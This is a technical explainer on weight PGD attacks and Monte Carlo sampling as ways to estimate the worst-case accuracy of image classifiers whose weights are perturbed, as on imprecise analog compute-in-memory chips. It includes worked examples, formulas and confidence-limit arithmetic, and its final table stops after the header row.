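# Weight PGD attacks as a baseline for the worst-case robustness of neural networks

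## Weight perturbations and worst-case accuracy

A weight PGD attack searches for a small change to a trained neural network's weights that makes the network perform as badly as possible. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, an optimisation method that moves in small steps and returns to a permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) adapted the attack in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* from an older attack on network inputs. The weights in a working device often differ slightly from the trained weights, and engineers want to know how badly the network could perform as a result. Researchers often compare new methods for finding this worst case with weight PGD. On several image classifiers, however, weight PGD does not come close to the true worst case.

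### Scores, loss and accuracy

A neural network computes its output by doing arithmetic on its input and its weights, which are numbers learned in training. In the plain networks that Tsai and colleagues analysed, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and every layer but the last then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. W denotes all the weights together, and f(W, x) denotes the output on an input x. A classifier outputs one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Its accuracy is the share of examples in a labelled dataset that it classifies correctly.

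Suppose a network is shown a picture of a cat and gives scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for horse. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, which here is 1.0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which gives 66%, 24% and 10%. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, or 0.42 in this case. If a change in the weights lowers the cat score to 0.9 and leaves the other scores the same, the loss rises to 0.94 and the network's answer changes to dog.

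Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong, whereas the loss changes continuously with the weights. The loss is therefore much easier to search with, because it has a usable gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight alone increased slightly. Training uses this gradient to lower the loss, and an attack on the weights uses it to raise the loss. However, the loss can rise without accuracy falling, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and an image that the network already misclassifies can keep raising the average.

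### Why deployed weights differ from trained ones

A network's weights can change deliberately or by accident. Engineers round weights to fewer bits to save memory, an attacker with access to the hardware can inject faults that flip chosen bits, and running memory at low voltage causes random bit flips. Tsai and colleagues list all of these as reasons to study weight perturbations, which are changes ΔW added to the weights while the inputs stay the same. Researchers have posed the worst-case problem most directly for a different kind of hardware, analog memory.

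An ordinary computer spends much of its time and energy moving numbers between memory and processor. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) explains how compute-in-memory hardware avoids most of that traffic by doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored. The chip stores each weight as a conductance (how readily a device lets current through) at a crossing point in a grid of wires. Inputs arrive as voltages along the rows. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along each column to give the weighted sum that the layer needs. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers commonly use two devices for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

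The drawback is that the devices are imprecise. Fabrication defects make them differ from one another, and a single device's conductance varies slightly each time it is programmed. Two chips carrying the same network will therefore make different mistakes.

The usual remedy is write-verify. The programming circuit sends a pulse to a device, reads back the conductance, adjusts it if it is off target, and repeats until the error falls within a tolerance. This is slow. *SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) cites a figure of more than a week to program one ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights.

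For anyone interested in worst cases, the attraction of write-verify is that a tolerance on every device implies a limit on every weight. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, worked this out for a weight of M bits spread over M/K devices that hold K bits each. If write-verify leaves every device within th of its target, the error of the whole weight is at most

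$$th_g = \sum_{i=0}^{M/K-1} th \cdot 2^{iK}.$$

When a 4-bit weight is stored on two 2-bit devices, the device with the high bits counts four times as much as the other. If each device's error is at most th, the weight's error is at most 5 × th on a scale from 0 to 15, or th/3 as a fraction of the full range. This per-weight limit is the perturbation bound, usually written ε outside the hardware literature.

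Yan, Hu and Shi set the bound to 0.03 in most of their experiments, but this value is less well supported than it looks. They give the device tolerance as both 0.1 and 0.06 in the same sentence, which would make the bound 0.033 or 0.02 as a fraction of the full range. In the *SWIM* paper, Yan and colleagues simulated write-verify with a tolerance of 0.06, and 0.03 is the standard deviation of the remaining errors, not their maximum. It seems safest to treat 0.03 as a convention for comparing methods, not as a measured property of a device.

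Real devices do not keep to a hard limit. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* describes NeuRRAM, a working chip in which a cell counted as programmed if its conductance was within 1 microsiemens of the target, on a scale that went up to 40 for image classifiers. Within the time allowed, 99% of cells got there, but their conductances then changed. Most of the change came in the first second after programming, and its standard deviation averaged about 2.8 microsiemens. Three rounds of reprogramming reduced this to about 2 microsiemens, or 5% of the maximum. If errors of that size follow a Gaussian curve, as the paper reports for most conductance levels, more than half of the cells would fall outside a limit of 3% of the range.

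Other measurements and models support this. The read step in write-verify is noisy, so *HARP* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) stops adjusting a cell only after several consecutive readings fall within tolerance. Stored values also keep changing for weeks. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) tracks memory cells 10, 30 and 60 days after programming, and the cells that drifted more on average also varied more from one to the next. According to *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), the programming error in two well-known kinds of memory device depends on the value stored, which a single limit for all weights ignores. A worst case computed under such a limit therefore describes an idealised chip, and the errors on a real chip can exceed the limit.

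### The allowed set and the lowest accuracy in it

Any claim about a worst case must specify which perturbations are allowed. For weights, the allowed set normally contains every ΔW whose entries are all at most ε in absolute value, so each weight can change by up to ε independently of the others. The appropriate set depends on the hardware. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) simulates an optical processor with four layers, each with eight adjustable quantities, such as the alignment and focus of the lenses. Its allowed set is the 32-dimensional box of settings in which every quantity is within its tolerance.

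Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy on a given dataset D that any single perturbation in the allowed set produces:

$$A_{\text{worst}}(\varepsilon) = \min_{\max|\Delta W| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\big|\{(x,t) \in D : \hat{y}(W+\Delta W, x) = t\}\big|}{|D|}$$

Here t is the correct label of input x, and ŷ is the class with the highest score under the changed weights. *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023) minimises the same count of correct answers, and *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still uses this formulation.

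Worst-case accuracy is measured under a single perturbation shared by all inputs, because a chip has one set of weights at a time. The theory in Tsai and colleagues uses a stricter notion of risk, which counts an example as a failure if any allowed perturbation breaks it, even if different examples need different perturbations. For a dataset of two pictures where either can be broken but no allowed ΔW breaks both, the worst-case accuracy is 50% and the per-example accuracy is 0%. Per-example accuracy can never be higher than worst-case accuracy, and it would be a mistake to compare figures from different papers without checking which version each used.

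Most hardware studies report average accuracy over random perturbations, not worst-case accuracy. They estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing a perturbation from a chosen distribution of device errors, measuring the network's accuracy, and repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. The same samples can also be used to estimate a low percentile of accuracy. *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators* (Yan, Qin et al., 2023) defines k-th percentile performance (KPP) as the accuracy that the network falls below under only k% of random perturbations. In the paper's illustration, the 5th percentile is 0.4623, so 5% of chips would score below about 46%. The paper estimates KPP by sorting the measured accuracies and counting up from the lowest. With 300 samples, a common number, the 1st percentile is the third-lowest accuracy.

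Worst-case accuracy depends only on the set of allowed perturbations, while an average or a percentile depends on their assumed distribution. Two engineers who agree on a tolerance will therefore agree on the worst case, even if they disagree about how errors are distributed within it. Worst-case accuracy also does not measure how likely the bad perturbation is, which is the main reason some researchers prefer a percentile. If every draw comes from inside the allowed set, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the average or any percentile. This condition often fails in practice. For example, Yan and colleagues draw errors from a Gaussian, which has no maximum, so some of their draws lie outside any fixed ε.

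### What a found perturbation proves

Nobody can compute worst-case accuracy by trying every possible perturbation. The version of LeNet (a small classifier of handwritten digits) in the *SWIM* experiments has about 105,000 weights. Even if each weight could only increase or decrease by exactly ε, the number of combinations would have more than 31,000 digits. Tsai and colleagues point out that the exact worst-case loss is hard to find even for one example, because the loss as a function of the weights can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one that isn't the highest.

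People therefore search for damaging perturbations, but a search gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, or equivalently a lower bound on the damage. Suppose a search finds a perturbation inside the allowed set that leaves 30% accuracy on the dataset. Worst-case accuracy is then at most 30%, however crude the search was, and anyone can confirm this by loading the changed weights and running the dataset again. Some other perturbation might still leave 10%. If the search instead starts from 97% and ends at 95%, the network may be robust or the search may have got stuck, and the 95% alone isn't enough to tell which. Roy and colleagues, who measure error instead of accuracy, write that search "only bounds the worst case from below".

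A table column headed "worst-case accuracy" may give only upper limits on the true worst case. Yan, Hu and Shi's 2023 article gives a figure of 4.27% for a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the unperturbed network scores 85.31%. They obtained the 4.27% with their own gradient search, but a second, faster search in the same article reached 1.51% under the same perturbation bound. The first figure was therefore a valid upper limit but not the worst case, and the second isn't guaranteed to be the worst case either.

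The lowest accuracy found by random sampling is also an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. So when two methods are run on the same network, dataset and set of allowed perturbations, the one that finds the lower accuracy is closer to the true worst case. Yan and colleagues compare their two searches this way. Showing that accuracy cannot fall below some level requires a certified bound, which is a proof that covers every allowed perturbation.

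Researchers use weight PGD in two ways, and its weaknesses affect each differently. One use is to estimate worst-case accuracy. Tsai and colleagues trained networks with several versions of a new loss function, ran 200 steps of the attack on each, and reported the remaining accuracy as the network's robust accuracy. A weak attack overestimates this accuracy. A training method could score well because it made the network more robust or because it made the gradient less useful to the attack, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

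The other use of weight PGD is as a baseline, a standard method whose result a new method has to beat. In their 2023 article, Yan and colleagues ran a modified weight PGD alongside their own search and called it "an auxiliary reference point". A weak baseline makes the new method look better than it is. Beating the baseline proves that the new search found a worse case on that network, but this is a modest result if the baseline was easy to beat. It also does not make the baseline's result an estimate of the worst case. Yan and colleagues had already written in 2022 that weight PGD was built to produce a successful attack, not to identify the worst case. Their modified version looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, whereas Tsai's original fixes ε in advance and tries to maximize the loss.

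## How the weight PGD attack works

Weight PGD grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. An early way to make them, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, then moves each pixel by ε in a single step in the direction that raises the loss. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), later work showed that this single step underestimates how vulnerable a network is.

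In 2017 Madry and colleagues replaced the single step with many smaller ones. In the notation of *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), their attack on an input x with label y is

$$x^{0} \sim \mathcal{U}(B_\varepsilon(x)), \qquad x^{k} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^{k-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell)\big).$$

B_ε(x) is the set of inputs within ε of x, α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the set back to the nearest point inside it. The attack takes steps to increase the loss, so "descent" in its name makes sense only as descent on the negative loss.

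The attack begins at a random point in the set. Madry and colleagues ran PGD on inputs from many random starting points and kept reaching similarly high losses. They argued from this that PGD reliably approximates the worst that any attack using only gradients could do. That conclusion may not hold for attacks on weights.

### The update rule

Tsai and colleagues kept the signed steps and the projection, and applied them to the weights:

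$$\widetilde W^{(0)} = W, \qquad \widetilde W^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{W,\varepsilon}\Big\{\widetilde W^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_W\, \ell(f_{\widetilde W^{(t)}}(x), y)\big)\Big\}$$

Each step computes the gradient of the loss at the current weights, keeps only its signs, and moves every weight by α in the direction that raises the loss. The attack then clips each weight to within ε of its trained value. For example, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a weight trained to 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three steps if its gradient stays positive. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, so clipping returns it to 0.53. It moves down only if its gradient becomes negative. The attack returns the perturbation, which is the difference between the final weights and the trained ones.

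Weight PGD uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, not its size, because the allowed set lets each weight move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. If the loss were exactly linear in the weights, each weight would contribute to it independently, so the loss would be highest when every weight moved the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, however small the gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020) derives this as one case of a general formula. A real network's loss is curved, so weight PGD recomputes the signs after every small step.

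Tsai and colleagues define sgn(0) as 1, whereas most numerical software returns 0. Read literally, their rule increases a weight even when the weight has no effect on the loss.

### Start, step size, data and cost

The attack starts at the trained weights with no random offset. If the data are fixed, it follows the same path every time, which makes the result easy to reproduce but leaves the rest of the allowed set unexplored. The trained weights are also an awkward starting point because training has usually made the gradient small there. Near a minimum, the damage a small perturbation can do depends mainly on the curvature of the loss. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows this by expanding the loss around the weights. The signs of the gradient at the first step may therefore be a poor guide to the most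 damaging perturbation.

The step size α and the number of steps have to suit ε. A weight needs at least ε/α steps to reach the edge of its range and 2ε/α to cross from one edge to the other. If α is too small, the attack ends before weights can reach the edge. If it is too large, weights jump back and forth across a maximum. Tsai and colleagues used 200 steps but did not report α. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which attacks inputs and weights together, reports 100 steps with a weight step size of 0.0005, so no weight can move more than 0.05.

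Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that this kind of search is sensitive to its settings, especially the step size. They used Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts its own step size, and found that it usually converged in about 20 steps. Convergence only means that the loss has stopped rising, possibly at a local maximum.

The loss in the rule is the ordinary classification loss, which is cross-entropy in the experiments by Tsai and colleagues. The gradient can be computed on the whole test set, on one fixed batch, or on a fresh batch at each step. This choice matters because a perturbation fitted to one batch may do less damage to the rest of the images, so the reported accuracy should be that of the final weights on the full dataset. Tsai and colleagues write the formula for a single pair (x, y) and do not specify which images they used to compute the gradient, so it is unclear whether their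 accuracies come from one perturbation shared by all images or from many.

Each step of the attack needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so a 200-step attack takes about as long as 600 forward passes on the same data. Random sampling needs only one forward pass per perturbation, so a fair comparison would give it about 600 draws for every 200-step attack.

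### The test on handwritten digits

Tsai and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Their network had four fully connected layers with 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, no bias terms, and between layers a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With 784 input pixels, it had 110,912 weights.

They trained some networks with cross-entropy alone and others with a loss that adds two penalties. The first penalizes an upper bound, derived from their theorems, on how far weight perturbations can shift the margin between classes. The second penalizes large weights. After training, they ran 200 steps of weight PGD over a range of ε and plotted test accuracy against ε. The area under this curve was about twice as large for the best network, which used both penalties, as for the network trained with cross-entropy alone. A 100-step attack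 led to the same conclusion.

The area is a crude summary because it depends on the range of ε plotted. Accuracy at specific values of ε is more informative. The ordinary network had 70% accuracy at ε = 0.001, 19% at 0.005 and just under 10% at 0.01, which is about as good as guessing. A network trained with the new loss had 80%, 50% and 40% at the same values. Its accuracy hardly changed when ε doubled to 0.02, which could mean that the network is really robust or that the attack stalled.

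Another trial by Tsai and colleagues gives firmer evidence that the attack can miss the worst case. They trained a network directly against weight PGD and concluded that this did not produce robust models. The network's accuracy under attack was 10% at ε = 0.001 but 14% at ε = 0.008. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with ε, because a larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If both figures come from the same network and images, the attack at 0.008 missed a perturbation at least as damaging as the one it had found at 0.001. The gap has little practical importance because this network was close to guessing, but it shows that 200 attack steps don't guarantee finding the worst case, even on a small classifier.

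### One perturbation for the whole dataset

A weight attack searches for a single change to the network that affects every image, whereas an input attack searches for a separate perturbation for each image. The weight attack has to find a compromise, because a change that makes the network misclassify one image may make another harder to misclassify. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes input perturbations as an example-wise "local" worst case and weight perturbations as a model-wise "global" one.

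Robustness to one kind of attack, on inputs or on weights, does not carry over to the other. In tests reported in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, a network trained against input perturbations was less robust to weight perturbations than one trained normally.

The formal risk in Tsai and colleagues does not require a compromise, because it lets each example have its own perturbation. For the loss, the relation between the two notions is

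$$\max_{\Delta W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(W+\Delta W) \;\;\le\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\Delta W_i}\; \ell_i(W+\Delta W_i),$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The left side is what a single faulty chip could suffer. The right side can only be larger or equal, because each example gets the perturbation that is worst for it.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) addresses the per-example question by deriving the smallest weight change that flips the label of one fixed input. This quantity matters to someone who tampers with a network to change one particular answer, but it does not measure how much accuracy a chip with imprecise memory could lose.

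Many experiments fall between the two. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) splits 1,000 test images into batches of 128 and searches for a separate weight perturbation for each batch. Foret and colleagues call the corresponding quantity m-sharpness, where m is the number of examples that share a perturbation. It gives the right side of the inequality when m = 1 and the left side when m is the size of the dataset. If the searches were perfect, splitting the data into smaller groups could raise the measured damage but never lower it. Two papers can therefore report different "worst-case" damage for the same network and the same ε just because they use different batch sizes.

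### Two examples and two weights

A classifier with two weights is small enough to check by hand. It computes w·x and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Let z be the label times the input, so that the classifier is right exactly when its score w·z is positive. Let w = (1, 1), and let the dataset be two examples, A with z = (2, −1) and B with z = (−1, 2). Both scores are 1, so accuracy is 100%. The attack may change each weight by at most ε = 0.4.

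A perturbation (a, b) changes the scores to

- 1 + 2a − b for example A,
- 1 − a + 2b for example B.

A perturbation can break either example alone. Setting a = −0.4 and b = 0.4 gives A a score of −0.2, and setting a = 0.4 and b = −0.4 gives B the same score. No single perturbation breaks both, because the scores add up to 2 + a + b, which is at least 1.2, so at least one score must be positive. Worst-case accuracy is therefore 50%, while the accuracy with a separate perturbation for each example is 0%.

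We now run weight PGD on both examples at once, using the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. At the starting weights, the gradient is (−0.54, 0.27) for A and (0.27, −0.54) for B. The loss on A rises fastest when the first weight goes down and the second goes up, and the reverse is true for B. The gradients sum to (−0.27, −0.27), so the attack lowers both weights. The two scores stay equal along this path, so the signs of the summed gradient never change. With α = 0.1, the attack reaches (−0.4, −0.4) after four steps, and clipping keeps it there on every later step.

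| Perturbation (a, b) | Score on A | Score on B | Total loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.627 | 100% |
| (−0.4, −0.4), where the attack ends | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.875 | 100% |
| (−0.4, 0.4) | −0.2 | 2.2 | 0.903 | 50% |
| (0.4, −0.4) | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.903 | 50% |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.441 | 100% |

The attack has raised the loss by about 40% without changing any of the classifier's answers. Anyone who treated this result as the worst case would conclude that the classifier is perfectly robust at this ε.

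This failure comes from the search, not the loss. The loss can rise without accuracy falling, but here maximizing it would have produced an error. For a linear classifier, the logistic loss is convex in the weights, so its maximum over the square of allowed perturbations must lie at a corner, and the two corners with the highest loss are the ones that make the classifier misclassify an example. On the way from (−0.4, −0.4) to (−0.4, 0.4), the loss first drops to about 0.82 before it climbs to 0.903, and an attack that only moves uphill cannot cross the dip. Starting from a different point, such as (−0.4, 0), would have worked.

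Random sampling does better here. Example A fails when b > 1 + 2a. Within the square, this region is a triangle with legs of 0.1 and 0.2 and an area of 0.01. Example B fails in a triangle of the same size. Together the triangles cover 0.02 of the square's 0.64, so a uniform random draw breaks an example 3.1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 100 draws succeeds is 1 − 0.96875¹⁰⁰, or about 96%.

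This example shows that a gradient attack can find less damage than random draws from the same allowed set. The example is contrived, because the two inputs mirror each other exactly and two weights are few enough for random draws to cover the whole square, so it doesn't tell us how often weight PGD gets stuck on a real network.

### Why ε depends on scale

The effect of a perturbation bound of 0.03 depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, so multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next layer by 10 gives a network that computes exactly the same function.

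A network with one weight u, a ReLU and then one weight v outputs v·ReLU(ux). With u = v = 1 and x = 1, the output is 1. If ε = 0.1, both weights can range from 0.9 to 1.1, and the output from 0.81 to 1.21. Rescaling to u = 10 and v = 0.1 leaves the output at 1, but with the same ε, u can now range from 9.9 to 10.1 and v from 0 to 0.2, so the output can range from 0 to 2.02.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this into a general argument about networks with ReLU layers. They were disputing the belief that networks generalise well when their loss is flat around the trained weights. They showed that one can shrink a layer and enlarge the next to compensate, without changing the network's predictions, until a perturbation of any chosen radius can set the shrunken layer to zero. The perturbed network then gives the same output for every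 input. They measured perturbations by their overall length, but the argument also works for a limit on each weight. Once every weight in the layer is smaller than ε, the allowed set includes a network that always gives the same answer, so worst-case accuracy is at most chance accuracy.

Rescaling can also make a network look more robust. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. As Andriushchenko and colleagues note, multiplying the weights just before it by a constant therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, even if the next layer isn't adjusted to compensate. If those weights are made ten times larger, a perturbation of fixed size ε changes them only a tenth as much in relative terms.

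The usual remedy is to measure each layer's perturbation against the layer itself. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* requires

$$\|\Delta W_l\| \le \gamma\, \|W_l\| \quad \text{for every layer } l,$$

where the double bars denote the overall size of the layer's weights and γ is a fraction. Rescaling a layer now rescales its allowed perturbations too. In the network with two weights, a 10% limit allows outputs from 0.81 to 1.21 both before and after the rescaling. The paper gives a second reason for the rule, which is that typical weights differ in size from layer to layer, so that one fixed number cannot suit them all.

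A suitable relative bound depends on whether the perturbation is random or adversarial. Stutz and colleagues let random perturbations be up to half as large as a layer's weights, but allowed only 0.075% when they searched for the worst direction. At larger values such as 0.5%, the loss along the directions this search found had already risen sharply.

Andriushchenko and colleagues go further and limit the change in each weight to a fraction of that weight's absolute value. This accounts for every rescaling of single weights that leaves the function unchanged, but it suits analog memory badly. A weight of zero could not change, whereas the devices that store a zero are imprecise like any others. A limit relative to the layer is closer to the hardware. If designers scale each layer so that its largest weight uses the full range of conductance, a tolerance stated as a fraction of that range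 is already relative to the layer.

No relative bound removes the problem entirely. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that rescaling is not the only way a large network can represent the same function with different weights, so a measure that is unaffected by rescaling can still change. This matters a great deal when comparing the robustness of two networks at the same ε, but hardly at all for a particular chip, because the errors will occur in the weights as stored.

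### The same search as a part of training

Researchers also search for damaging weight perturbations during training, usually to make a network perform better on new data. They minimise the loss at the worst point near the current weights, so that training settles in regions where the loss is low all around. Tsai and colleagues observe that this creates a difficulty input attacks do not have, because the search that raises the loss and the training that lowers it both act on the same weights.

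Adversarial weight perturbation, the method named in the 2020 paper's title, addresses a large gap in robustness between training and test data. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against perturbed images resisted attack on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. The method perturbs the training images to raise the loss, then finds a weight perturbation v that raises it further. It computes the training gradient at w + v, then subtracts v so that the update applies to the original weights. The search for v uses the raw gradient, scaled to the size of each layer, rather than the gradient's signs. It takes one step by default, which the paper found sufficient.

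Sharpness-aware minimization, which Foret and colleagues introduced in the same year, does the same without perturbing the images. It also takes one step to the edge of the allowed set, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. If the allowed set limits each weight separately, the step to the edge is identical to one step of weight PGD with α = ε. Foret and colleagues got better results by limiting the overall length of the perturbation instead. Each update needs two gradient computations, so they made the comparison fair by letting ordinary training run twice as long. Their method still reduced the error of a ResNet-152 classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 20.3% to 18.4%.

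The approach also applies to models other than classifiers. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) uses PGD on weights with a layer-relative bound to train networks that predict the quality of proposed designs, such as protein sequences.

One step would be a poor way to estimate worst-case accuracy, but it seems to be enough for training, which only needs a useful direction for the next update. Foret and colleagues found that networks generalised better when fewer examples shared a perturbation. That makes the search less representative of a single faulty chip, which would apply the same weight errors to every example.

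Stutz and colleagues tested the one-step search by running a stronger search on the trained networks, with 20 steps from each of 10 random starts. When this search perturbed weights and images together, the loss on CIFAR-10 rose by 6.48 for ordinary adversarial training and by 2.68 with adversarial weight perturbation. The rise was even smaller, 0.69, with AutoAugment, which varies the training images but does not search over weights.

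## What random sampling of perturbations can find

Monte Carlo sampling doesn't use gradients, so it cannot get stuck at a local maximum the way weight PGD can. It worked better than weight PGD in the classifier with two weights. In a network with tens of thousands of weights, random draws almost never come near the most damaging perturbation, although they still give a reliable estimate of how often serious damage occurs.

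### How a Monte Carlo evaluation works

Random sampling requires a distribution of weight errors, and papers choose different ones. *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (Yan, Juan and colleagues, 2021) adds an independent Gaussian error to every weight, with mean zero and a spread of 0.04 based on measurements of physical devices. *CorrectNet* (2022) uses a log-normal distribution, which multiplies each weight by a random positive factor. Unlike Gaussian errors, these errors cannot change a weight of zero or flip a weight's sign. A result under one distribution may therefore not hold under the other.

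The experimenter then draws one error for every weight, adds the errors to the trained weights, and measures accuracy on the whole dataset. Each set of errors simulates one chip, and the experimenter usually keeps simulating chips until the average accuracy stops changing much. The standard error of the average is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of accuracy between chips and N is the number of chips, so simulating a hundred times as many chips makes the average ten times as precise. *NeFT* (2023), which presents a method for training networks to tolerate device errors, reports this average. *CorrectNet* reports both the average and the standard deviation.

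The average accuracy over random perturbations can stabilize long before sampling finds anything close to the minimum. Suppose accuracy is usually about 95%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, but one perturbation in 100,000 reduces it to 10%. After 1,000 draws, the average has a standard error of about 0.06 points. The rare perturbations lower the true average by less than 0.001 points, and there is a 99% chance that the 1,000 draws include none of them. In that case, the experimenter would see a stable average of about 95% and a lowest accuracy of 88% or 89%, with no evidence that accuracy can fall to 10%.

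Fitting a curve to the draws doesn't solve this problem. Yan and colleagues ran LeNet on one fixed image under 10,000 draws and found that the change in each of the ten output scores closely followed a Gaussian. They found the same for six other networks, including one with 110 layers. They attribute this to each output adding up many independent errors. However, they measured the fit over 100 intervals, which mainly tests the middle of the distribution, so it is weak evidence about outcomes too rare to appear in 10,000 draws.

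### Confidence limits and the 59-draw rule

Sampling does support precise statements about frequency. Call a draw bad if it leaves accuracy below some threshold, and let p be the probability of a bad draw. The chance that N independent draws include no bad one is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

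If none of 1,000 randomly drawn perturbations is bad, the 95% upper confidence limit on p, the probability that a draw is bad, is about 0.3%. If p were any higher, 1,000 draws would include no bad perturbation less than 5% of the time.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this to any number of bad draws. If k of N draws are bad, the upper end of the interval is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer bad draws is 2.5%, and the lower end is the value at which the probability of k or more is 2.5%. For example, three bad draws in 1,000 give an interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. The interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than the usual Gaussian approximation, which fails badly for small counts and gives an interval of zero width when no draws are bad.

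With no bad draws, the upper end of the two-sided interval is about 3.7/N instead of 3/N, because the chance of error allowed on that side is 2.5% instead of 5%. Roy and colleagues use this version. None of their 1,000 random optical devices had an error as large as the one they found by search, so they put the probability of drawing such a device at 0.37% or less. A claim about many networks at once needs a looser limit. Splitting a 5% chance of error across 120 models gives a one-sided limit of 0.78%, which they report for all their models together.

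Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic to decide how many simulations to run. Under a rule named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, they run 59 and take the worst result as an upper limit on the 95th percentile. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below that percentile, so the probability that all 59 fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.049. The worst result is above the 95th percentile with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.951. With 58 runs, this probability would be 0.949, just short of 95%.

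This rule needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its limit is imprecise. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried it on a standard Gaussian, whose 95th percentile is 1.645. They got a limit of 2.313, which is 41% too high. Overestimating is cautious when setting a safety limit, but it makes the rule a poor way to estimate the percentile itself.

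For accuracy, the rule applies to the lowest value. The lowest accuracy in 59 draws is below the 5th percentile with 95% confidence, and reaching the same confidence for the 1st percentile takes 299 draws. Researchers often estimate k-th percentile performance from 300 draws by taking the third-lowest accuracy as the 1st percentile, but that value has only a 58% chance of being at or below the true 1st percentile. The lowest of the 300 has a 95% chance, so it is a more cautious estimate.

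These limits cover only how often damage occurs, not how severe it is. A thousand draws without damage give the same limit of 0.3% whether the perturbations they missed would reduce accuracy to 85% or to zero. Qin and colleagues think plain Monte Carlo is unlikely to capture the true tail when there are very many weights, even with many runs.

### Why random errors mostly cancel

For a small perturbation, the change in the loss is approximately linear in the weight changes:

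$$\Delta \ell \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\, \Delta W_i,$$

where d is the number of weights and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight i. A single signed step of size ε makes every term positive, so the worst increase in this linear model is ε Σ|gᵢ|.

Now let each error be uniform between −ε and ε. It has mean zero and variance ε²/3. About half of the terms raise the loss and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The variances of independent errors add up, which gives the total a standard deviation of

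$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i} g_i^2} \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

Dividing the worst increase by this standard deviation shows how far out in the distribution the worst case lies:

$$\frac{\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|}{\varepsilon \|g\|_2/\sqrt{3}} \;=\; \sqrt{3}\;\frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\|g\|_2} \;=\; \sqrt{3d} \quad \text{if all } |g_i| \text{ are equal.}$$

With 60,000 weights, the linear worst case is 424 standard deviations from the mean. The sum of so many independent errors is nearly Gaussian, and the largest of N Gaussian draws grows slowly with N. It averages about 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 draws and 4.4 for 100,000, so 100,000 draws would reach only about 1% of the linear worst case.

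| Number of weights or settings | Worst case, in standard deviations | Share reached by the most damaging of 1,000 draws | Share reached by the most damaging of 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
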